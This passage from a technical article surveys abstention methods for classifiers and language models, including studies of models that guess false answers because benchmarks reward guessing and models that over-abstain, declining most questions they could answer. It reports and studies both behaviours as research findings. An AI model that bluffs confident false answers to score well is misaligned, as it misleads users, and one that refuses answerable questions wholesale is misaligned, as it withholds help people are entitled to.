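4. If b is below the target, try a lower cut-off, and otherwise a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, for ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds.

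Dividing δ by the number of rounds allows for the chance that one of the cut-offs tried does well by luck. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.1%, there are 13 rounds. If a cut-off lets through 1,000 examples without an error, b is 0.94%. If it lets through only 100 without an error, b is 9%, so a strict target requires a lot of held-out data.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network that was right 93.5% of the time. They set the cut-offs on about 5,000 photographs and checked them on another 5,000.

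| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

These networks are about a decade old, and a more accurate one would probably answer more cases at the same targets. The guarantee does not depend on the network or the confidence score. A score that ranks cases badly reduces coverage and may leave no cut-off that meets the target, but the bound b remains valid.

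### Training a separate rejector

In 2016, Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri proposed training two functions together, a *predictor* h that gives an answer and a *rejector* r. The system releases the answer when r is positive and abstains otherwise. The training data are ordinary labelled examples. As in Chow's rule, an error incurs a loss of 1, abstaining incurs a loss of c, and a correct answer incurs none.

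Training adjusts a model in small steps, which does not work with a cost that jumps between these values. A smooth substitute is needed. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, one version is

exp(−y h(x)) × exp(r(x)) + c × exp(−r(x)).

The first term is large when the predictor h is wrong and the rejector r accepts its answer, and the second is large when r rejects an answer. Keeping the sum small lowers r wherever h is often wrong.

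Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, extended this to more than two classes. They proved that many standard losses cannot be used in the joint version. Because the losses they found to work can be hard to optimise, they also proposed a two-stage version, which trains the predictor in the usual way, freezes it and then trains only the rejector. Each example now contributes exp(r) to the loss if the predictor gets it wrong, plus c × exp(−r) in either case.

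If the predictor is wrong on a share q of similar cases, the average cost is smallest at

r = ½ ln(c/q).

The value of r is positive when the error rate q is less than c, so the rejector follows Chow's rule even though the predictor never outputs a probability. With c = 0.2, an error rate of 5% gives r = 0.69 and the system answers, while an error rate of 40% gives r = −0.35 and it abstains.

A separate rejector can help when the predictor is too simple to indicate where it fails. Mao and colleagues give an example in which the cases are points in a disc. On one side of a line, the labels are coin flips. On the other side, a second line separates the two classes perfectly. A linear predictor can learn the second line, but its confidence grows with distance from that line, so it is confident about many of the points with random labels. A linear rejector can learn the first line and abstain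 on all of those points.

### An extra output for abstaining

The decision to abstain can also be part of the classifier. A network with K classes gets an extra output, and the system abstains when that output is high. Unlike an "unknown" class, the extra output has no labeled training examples, so the network has to learn from its own errors when to use it.

*Deep Gamblers*, a 2019 paper by Liu Ziyin and colleagues, treats each example as a horse race. The network splits a stake of 1 between the classes and a reserve that it keeps. A bet on the correct class pays o times the amount, and the other bets are lost. Training maximises the average of

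log(o × p_y + p_reserve),

where p_y is the share bet on the correct class.

Suppose the payoff o is 1.5 and there are two classes. If a picture has a 90% chance of showing a cat, the best strategy is to bet 70% of the stake on "cat" and keep 30% in reserve. If the chance is 70%, the best bet is only 10% of the stake. Below 67%, or 1/o, it is best to keep the whole stake. The payoff therefore determines when abstaining is best, as the cost of rejection does in Chow's rule. After training, the designer picks a cut-off for the reserve, and the system abstains whenever the reserve is above it.

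### Deferring to an expert

All these methods assign the same penalty to every abstention. But if a person takes over the rejected cases, the penalty should depend on how well that person handles them. A program that estimates a 60% chance that its reading of a scan is correct should still answer if the radiologist would be right only 55% of the time, but at 85% it should defer if the radiologist would be right 95% of the time and the review adds little work.

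*Learning to defer* trains a system on these differences. Each training example includes the correct label and the answer the expert gave. In a 2018 paper, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel gave the system a probability s of deferring on each case and minimised

(1 − s) × the model's loss + s × the expert's loss.

They reported that deferral could make the combined system more accurate and less biased, even when the simulated experts were themselves biased or inconsistent.

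Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) instead added a "defer" output to the softmax over the K classes. The loss on each example is −log p_y, where y is the true class, plus −log p_defer if the expert was right. At its minimum, each class output is proportional to the probability of that class, and the "defer" output is proportional to the probability that the expert is right. Suppose a scan has a 70% chance of being healthy and a 30% chance of showing a tumour, and the radiologist is right about 90% of such scans. The outputs are 37% for healthy, 16% for tumour and 47% for "defer", so the system defers.

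This reasoning assumes a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. Mao and colleagues report that later work in 2023 showed that losses of this kind can miss a perfect solution when the family of models is limited, even if the family contains one. In practice, someone also has to record what the expert would have said about many cases, and the expert's accuracy may change once the expert sees only the hard ones.

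### Plain confidence against special training

Mao and colleagues compared their methods with two losses that train an extra abstain output, Mozannar and Sontag's loss and a 2022 loss by Yuzhou Cao and colleagues. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The figures are average costs in percent over three runs.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
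|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output, Mozannar and Sontag's loss | 1.61 | 4.48 | 10.40 |
| Extra output, Cao and colleagues' loss | 2.16 | 3.62 | 14.99 |
| Predictor and rejector trained together | 2.22 | 3.64 | 14.99 |
| Rejector trained after the predictor | 0.94 | 3.31 | 9.23 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv had expected training both parts together to give the best results. Here the two-stage version did better on all three datasets, probably because its loss is easier to minimise. This is convenient for anyone who already has a trained model that would be expensive to retrain.

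The table leaves out a plain confidence cut-off. Mao and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Cao and colleagues in which it did worse than the extra-output losses. Other comparisons favour plain confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the top softmax probability with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. The two methods performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout.

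*Towards Better Selective Classification*, a 2023 paper by Leo Feng and colleagues, helps to explain the conflicting results. They took networks trained with special abstention methods, including *Deep Gamblers*, and got better results when they used the ordinary class probabilities, instead of the built-in abstention signal, to decide when to abstain. The special training had produced better classifiers, but the built-in signal was not the best way to decide when they should abstain. A 2024 benchmark of 18 methods on 44 datasets, by Andrea Pugnana and colleagues, found that no method was best overall. A cut-off on softmax confidence is therefore a sensible first choice, and a more elaborate method should replace it only if it performs better on the designer's own data.

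### When new cases differ from the old ones

The guarantee from held-out data assumes that new cases come from the same distribution. Suppose a program answers 80% of clear scans and gets 1% of those answers wrong, and answers 30% of blurred scans and gets 20% of those wrong. If 5% of scans are blurred, its selective risk is 1.4%. If a worn-out scanner raises the share of blurred scans to 50%, the selective risk rises to 6.2% with the same cut-off.

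Coverage also falls, from 78% to 55%, and the hospital can see that without knowing any correct labels. But it would get no such warning if the program were highly confident about the new scans, and programs are often too confident on unfamiliar inputs. In that case, the hospital would have to label a sample of recent scans and reset the cut-off.

### Answering only when every possible rule agrees

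A different kind of guarantee holds however the inputs change, but it needs strong assumptions about the labels. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the true rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules, called *hypotheses*. Each labelled example rules out the hypotheses that get it wrong. The system answers a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses agree on it. The true rule is always one of them, so every answer the system gives is correct.

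No other error-free method can answer more cases. Suppose a method answers "cat" in a case where one remaining hypothesis gives "cat" and another gives "dog". Both hypotheses fit all the data, so either could be the true rule, and the answer "cat" could be wrong.

For example, suppose a seal fails above some unknown pressure. In tests, the highest pressure it survived was 40 and the lowest at which it failed was 55. Any limit between the two fits the data. The system should predict that the seal will hold up to 40 and fail at 55 or above, and it should abstain in between.

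The gap shrinks as tests accumulate. If the test pressures are random, a new one falls in the gap only if it is closer to the true limit than all earlier ones on its side. Among the n earlier tests and the new one, at most two are the closest on their side, and each test is equally likely to be the newest. The chance of abstaining is therefore at most 2/(n + 1). Coverage is at least 80% after 9 tests, 98% after 99 and 99.8% after 999. If the system learns the result each time, it will abstain on average on at most about 14 of the first 1,000 cases.

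*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show what abstention adds when an opponent can insert cases. If a system must always answer, an opponent can keep causing errors by choosing pressures inside the gap, however many results the system has seen. A system that abstains in the gap makes no errors and still answers nearly all the ordinary cases.

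With a finite number N of hypotheses and m examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

with probability 1 − δ. For 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, that is 92.8%.

With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can be zero. Suppose the seal fails only within one narrow band of pressures, perhaps because of a vibration. Even after a thousand successful tests, the band could lie between any two neighboring test pressures, so the system has to abstain on every new pressure. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a similar case for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line. They also show that such classifiers can reach useful coverage on easier data, such as a mixture of normal distributions.

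Allowing a few errors solves the problem of narrow bands. Goel and colleagues describe a rule that answers when the nearest tested pressures on either side had the same result, and abstains when their results differed. Each error reveals a band, or a gap between two bands, that earlier tests had not found. If there are at most d bands, the rule makes at most d errors.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because a single one can rule out the true hypothesis. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, deal with data that no hypothesis fits perfectly. As *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) explains, this approach drops a hypothesis only if it makes more errors than the best one. The system can then match the best hypothesis on the cases it answers, but it can now make errors. The exact method is generally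 too slow to run, so Wiener and El-Yaniv use an approximation.

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies the idea to neural networks. The network turns each picture into a point in space, and the method assumes a limit L on how fast one class's lead over the others can change with distance. If "cat" leads by at least 2 at a labelled picture and L is 1, every classifier that meets these conditions must also answer "cat" within a distance of 2. The method answers there and abstains where the labelled pictures leave more than one class possible. It certifies only that these classifiers agree, so if the network places an unusual dog among the cats, they will all wrongly answer "cat".

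### Returning several labels

A system that cannot decide between "cat" and "dog" can still report that the animal is one of the two. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a designer has 99 held-out pictures, records the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label of each, and finds that the tenth lowest is 0.15. For a new picture, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the new picture comes from the same distribution, the probability of its correct label is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 probabilities, so it falls below the cut-off at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate.

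Prediction sets are useful when someone can act on a short list, such as a doctor choosing which tests to order. They are a poor substitute for abstention if the system acts only when the set contains a single label. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) points out that the guarantee does not apply to those cases separately. Suppose a system returns both labels for 60 pictures out of 100 and a single label for the other 40, and ten of those single labels are wrong. The sets contain the right label 90% of the time, as promised, but the single labels are wrong 25% of the time.

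### Undecided results in hypothesis tests

A test for a disease can flag healthy people or clear ill ones. Ndaoud and colleagues limit both error rates among the people the test classifies, again by abstaining when a result falls between two thresholds.

How many people a test must leave undecided to reach a given error rate depends heavily on how well its measurement separates the two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and the measurement is normally distributed in each, with averages four standard deviations apart. A forced choice misclassifies 2.3% of people, and leaving 4% undecided reduces the error rate among the rest to 1%. If the averages are only two standard deviations apart, a forced choice misclassifies 16%, and the test must leave 81% undecided to reach 1%.

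Thresholds set on limited data may also miss their targets. Ndaoud and colleagues used records of 6,172 defendants in the United States to predict who would reoffend, with a target of 5% for both error rates. The system left about 98% of defendants undecided. Among the new cases it did decide, it wrongly flagged 9.6% of the people who did not reoffend and wrongly cleared 12.1% of those who did.

The method picks thresholds that meet the targets on a calibration sample but, as Ndaoud and colleagues say, offers no guarantee for new cases. The calibration sample had about 1,500 people, so if the system decided about 2% of them, the thresholds depended on only about 30 cases. Even if all 30 decisions were correct, the true error rate could still be over 9%.

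### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can raise a system's overall accuracy while making the system worse for some people. Suppose a classifier handles 100 cases from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 76 of 80 right | 24 of 40 right |
| Low confidence | 14 of 20 right | 45 of 60 right |
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 90% | 69% |
| Accuracy if it answers only at high confidence | 95% | 60% |

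Abstaining at low confidence raises overall accuracy from 79.5% to 83.3%. But the gap between the groups grows from 21 to 35 percentage points, and the system answers twice as many cases from group A.

Erik Jones and colleagues found this pattern in real data in a 2021 paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Across five image and text datasets, abstention often widened accuracy gaps between groups, and accuracy for some groups fell as the system abstained more. One dataset contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, most of them against a matching background. A classifier that relies on the background will confidently misclassify a waterbird photographed on land, so raising the confidence cut-off removes other cases first and keeps these errors.

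Their remedy was to train the classifier to do well on the group where it does worst. When the groups had similar accuracy before abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. This training method requires group labels, and someone has to think of the relevant groups in advance.

Other methods keep the classifier and change only the selection rule. Ndaoud and colleagues mention two, by Schreuder and Chzhen in 2021 and by Rava and colleagues in 2026. A designer could also run Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure separately for each group, so that the error limit applies to each one, but this requires enough labelled cases from the smallest group. It would not help group B in the table, where the classifier is right less often at high confidence than at low. No cut-off would bring the error rate down to 5%, so the system would have to pass all of group B's cases to a person until someone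 trained a better classifier.

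## Why language models guess instead of abstaining

A language model can decline any question by writing "I don't know". But *benchmarks*, the tests that developers use to compare models, usually award one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, so a guess never scores below an abstention.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why models still *hallucinate*, or produce plausible but false statements. The paper compares two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when unsure and one that always guesses. Suppose each model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The cautious model scores 60. The guesser scores 64 on average and ranks higher, although it gives an average of 36 false answers. If the scoring deducted a point for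 each false answer, the guesser would average only 28.

Developers train and select models partly to do well on benchmarks, so the scoring can affect how models behave with users. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination will help while the best-known benchmarks still penalise abstention, and they want those benchmarks to change their scoring. Their comparison shows that the scoring encourages guessing, but not how much of the guessing it causes.

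### False statements from error-free text

Benchmark scores mostly influence *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. In the earlier stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the text contains none.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as one of its examples. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a particular date cannot work it out from others.

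The general argument links generating statements to classifying them. Take a set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are false. Now imagine a true-or-false test in which half the statements come from the training text, and so are valid, and half are false ones picked at random. A pretrained model can take this test because it gives every statement some probability of being generated. It accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E| and otherwise rejects it. Its error rate on the test then sets a minimum for the share of its own output that is false:

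false share of output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between how often statements above the cut-off appear in the model's output and in the training text. It should be small for a model that imitates the text well. The proof adds up the false output on either side of the cut-off.

1. Suppose the model accepts a share a of the false statements. It generates each of these with a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share a of its output.
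2. Suppose the model rejects a share b of the training text. It must then produce statements below the cut-off at least b − δ of the time. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The remainder, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, is false.
3. Half the test statements are false and half are valid, so the error rate on the test is (a + b)/2. Adding the amounts from steps 1 and 2 gives the formula.

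Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. If a model gets 10% of the test wrong and δ is 2%, at least 17.7% of the birthdays it generates are false.

The formula also reproduces a 2024 result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Statisticians use the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much they have not seen, and a model cannot infer a birthday missing from its training text.

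Even so, a finished assistant need not hallucinate. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements. It would imitate the training text poorly, but post-training can move a model away from imitation. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, describes hallucinations as avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain.

### Putting the scoring rule in the question

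Even a well-designed model cannot choose the right threshold if nobody tells it how much a wrong answer matters. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, April 2026).

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the rule, in which the question states a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so the model should answer only if p is above t. At t = 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from every score and multiplying by 4 turns the rule into an equivalent exam that gives one point for a correct answer, deducts three for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank.

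Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four frontier models. According to Moon, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored less than they would have by abstaining on every question. So fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct at the 0.75 threshold, and fewer than 90% at the 0.9 threshold.

### Accuracy and hallucination on AA-Omniscience

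Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* contains factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declined questions count as zero. To get a high net score, a model should therefore answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly.

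Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the proportion of those questions that it answered wrongly, is roughly 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, 4%.

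The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and on those Fable 5.2 guesses much more often than the Gemini models do. Its rate of 57% does not mean that most of its answers are false. If it declined the remaining nine questions, it answered 91 and got 12 wrong, a selective risk of about 13%.

The Gemini models give fewer correct answers, either because they are more cautious or because they know less. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so no other model scores above 64. A model with a net score in that range and a hallucination rate of 4% can have an accuracy of at most about 66%.

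Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a cautious model answers 65% of questions correctly and has a 4% hallucination rate, so it answers 4% of the remaining 35% wrongly, or 1.4% of all questions. If a correct answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts L, this model scores 65 − 1.4L per 100 questions and Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L. Fable 5.2 is better when L is below about 1.3. If the cautious model's accuracy were only 50%, Fable 5.2 would be better when L is below about 2.9.

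A low hallucination rate can also result from over-abstention. Suppose Fable 5.2 declined 20 of the 79 questions it now answers correctly. It would still give 12 false answers, but out of 41 failures instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would fall to 29%. A model that declined everything would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, 8%, which shows that a low rate does not require much knowledge.

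### Tests of threshold compliance

A model that abstains often may only be reacting to the word "abstain", not following a stated threshold. Moon tested this with four small open models, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which have between 3 and 8 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Moon used versions of each model saved at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 *checkpoints*, and asked them short factual questions.

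With a threshold of 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. But with this line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of questions on which models abstained, including some larger models that Moon tested separately.

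| Model | No added line, t = 0.5 | No added line, t = 0.9 | Added line, t = 0.5 | Added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| Phi-4 14B | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 66 | 79 | 80 |

At 93%, abstention had little room to rise, but Mistral and Phi-4 had plenty of room and also barely responded. Without the added line, the 12 checkpoints abstained less at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more. On up to 40% of its questions, a checkpoint declined at one threshold and then answered at a higher one, which is inconsistent unless the stated threshold changed its estimate of being right.

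Other wording changes also had large effects. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

The checkpoints' knowledge was limited, so a lot of abstention was justified. With the added line and a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When it had to answer those questions, it got only 32% right. If it could not tell the easy ones from the hard ones, declining them all would have been the best policy.

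But the checkpoints could partly tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its own answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes" and adjusted it using questions with known answers. A simple program outside the model then compared the adjusted probability with the threshold. The figures are averages over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Share answered, added line | Accuracy, added line | Share answered, outside program | Accuracy, outside program |
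|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the outside program answered more than six times as many questions as the added line and scored clearly better. On Kalai and colleagues' scale, it gained 0.092 points per question over always abstaining, compared with 0.025 for the added line. At the two higher thresholds, the scores were so close that the program offered little benefit.

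The program also relied on having its probabilities adjusted with questions like those in the test. When Moon adjusted them using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested the program on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the program answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question. A cut-off set on clear scans has the same weakness when it is used on blurred ones.

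A model might ignore a threshold because it has no good estimate of whether its answer is correct. To test this, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the probability is 0.7, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where perfect compliance scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the checkpoints averaged 0.037.

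They did somewhat better, at 0.182, when the task was abstract, with no question or answer. Some of them weighed their own view of the answer along with the stated probability, so the test does not completely isolate the failure. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with their answers in view. But when they had to judge their answers themselves, with the added line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

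Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 in the skill, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to at least 93% when Moon added an instruction to keep replies to a few words. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the instruction to be brief removed its caution too.

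These results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study did abstain more at higher thresholds, so failing to adjust to the threshold at all may be a weakness of smaller models.

### Rewards, penalties and plain permission

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, responds to announced payoffs, but not in the way the payoffs require. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model how many points it would receive for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". When it abstained, they made it give its best guess to see which abstentions had prevented errors and which had withheld correct answers.

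The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs by Chow's rule.

| Points for correct, wrong, abstaining | Threshold implied | Errors withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold had almost no effect, while raising the reward for abstaining by the same factor had a large one. Even so, GPT-5 mini still gave many answers when any answer was certain to score less than abstaining. Moon found that the smaller models barely responded to the reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that models may respond to whether abstention is rewarded but only weakly to the size of the reward.

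Inviting a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain can make it abstain far too often. On PopQA, this instruction cut the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 29%, and the model withheld more than half of the correct answers it would otherwise have given. The share answered by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 96% to 0.2%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions and gave 84% of the correct answers it would otherwise have given.

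Zong and colleagues got better results with a prompt that combined payoffs, a request for a confidence figure and a few principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions and kept 81% of its correct answers. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% of questions. A cut-off on its stated confidence, set so that it also answered 56%, kept 82% of the correct answers and withheld slightly more errors. On the other two models, the combined prompt did better than a cut-off.

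### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Although models respond poorly to thresholds, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that confidence does affect whether they abstain. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice. They adjusted these probabilities to match its accuracy on other questions. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

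GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low. Confidence was a far better predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and a 10-percentage-point rise in confidence made abstention about 12 percentage points less likely. Confidence still left much of the variation in abstention unexplained.

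This policy was very cautious. Under forced choice, GPT-4o got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. When allowed to abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong and declined the other 566. Abstaining therefore avoided 229 wrong answers but lost 337 right ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. The prompt encouraged caution by stating that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

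To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activity over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, and over another 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They then shifted its activity along the difference between the two averages as it answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

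About two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in the model's confidence from the abstain option to the real answers, and about a quarter came from a change in how it used that confidence. The experiment shows that this internal signal controls abstention, but the signal may represent a preference for abstaining as well as confidence, because the researchers picked the questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the abstain option.

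In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Both the threshold and the model's confidence affected abstention, but the models were far from following the threshold exactly. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed this instruction would never abstain.

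The prompt's wording also affected how often models abstained here. Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. These results are compatible with Moon's, because a model can abstain mainly on the questions where it is least confident even if the total number of abstentions depends more on the wording than on the threshold.

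### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for the point at which a model settles on answering. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some questions were unanswerable, for example because they had no known answer or came with a text that left out the necessary information.

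A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Before each token, it calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues collected the tokens with which models begin replies such as "I don't know" and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The *commit-abstain margin* is

highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token,

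measured just before the model writes its first token. A positive margin favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made its top answering token about 26 times as probable as its top abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched what models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was still above zero, favouring answering, for between 11% and 41% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

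To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into parts. The models process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text, and a small network that processes the result. Each head and network adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the scores. The margin is therefore the sum of positive and negative contributions from these components.

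The researchers then attached to each component an adjustable gate that could pass or block its output, and adjusted all the gates together in three runs.

1. They set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, they added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed shut were interfering with this goal, and the researchers labelled them abstention-promoting.
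3. Starting again from the same settings, they added pressure to shut every gate. Components whose gates stayed open were needed, and they labelled these commitment-promoting.

The components with either label make up the *commit-abstain circuit*. They were a small minority of components in every model, with a median of 5.2%.

Commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier than abstention-promoting ones. In every model, more than twice as many had appeared by 60% to 70% of the way through the layers, and the numbers evened out only near the end. The margin also rose through the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions that the model eventually declined. It then dropped sharply on those questions. On unanswerable questions that the model wrongly answered, it kept rising until 90% of the way through and then fell too late to get below zero.

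The late signals are also weak. When the researchers multiplied the output of the components that promote abstention by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the components that promote commitment had the opposite effects of about the same size.

The two kinds of output had different effects when amplified much more strongly. Multiplying the commitment-promoting outputs by 10 nearly eliminated wrongful abstention, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions when the abstention-promoting outputs were multiplied by 1,000. Because the models rescale the running total between layers, the later layers respond almost entirely to an output amplified that much. The abstention signal therefore did not guarantee abstention even when it was nearly the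 only signal reaching those layers.

Removing the commitment-promoting components changed far more decisions from abstaining to answering than the reverse, so the labels should not be taken too literally. The removal also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components apparently carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the model towards answering it.

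Nguyen and colleagues built a better abstention policy by training a small network to use the separate contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32% of answerable questions to 12.7%.

The policy reduces over-abstention more than it reduces hallucination. The published figures are consistent with a test in which half the questions are answerable. If so, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell only from about 30% to 24%, and most of the improvement came from answering questions they had wrongly declined. A designer who cares more about avoiding false answers could raise the policy's cut-off, but models would then abstain more often.

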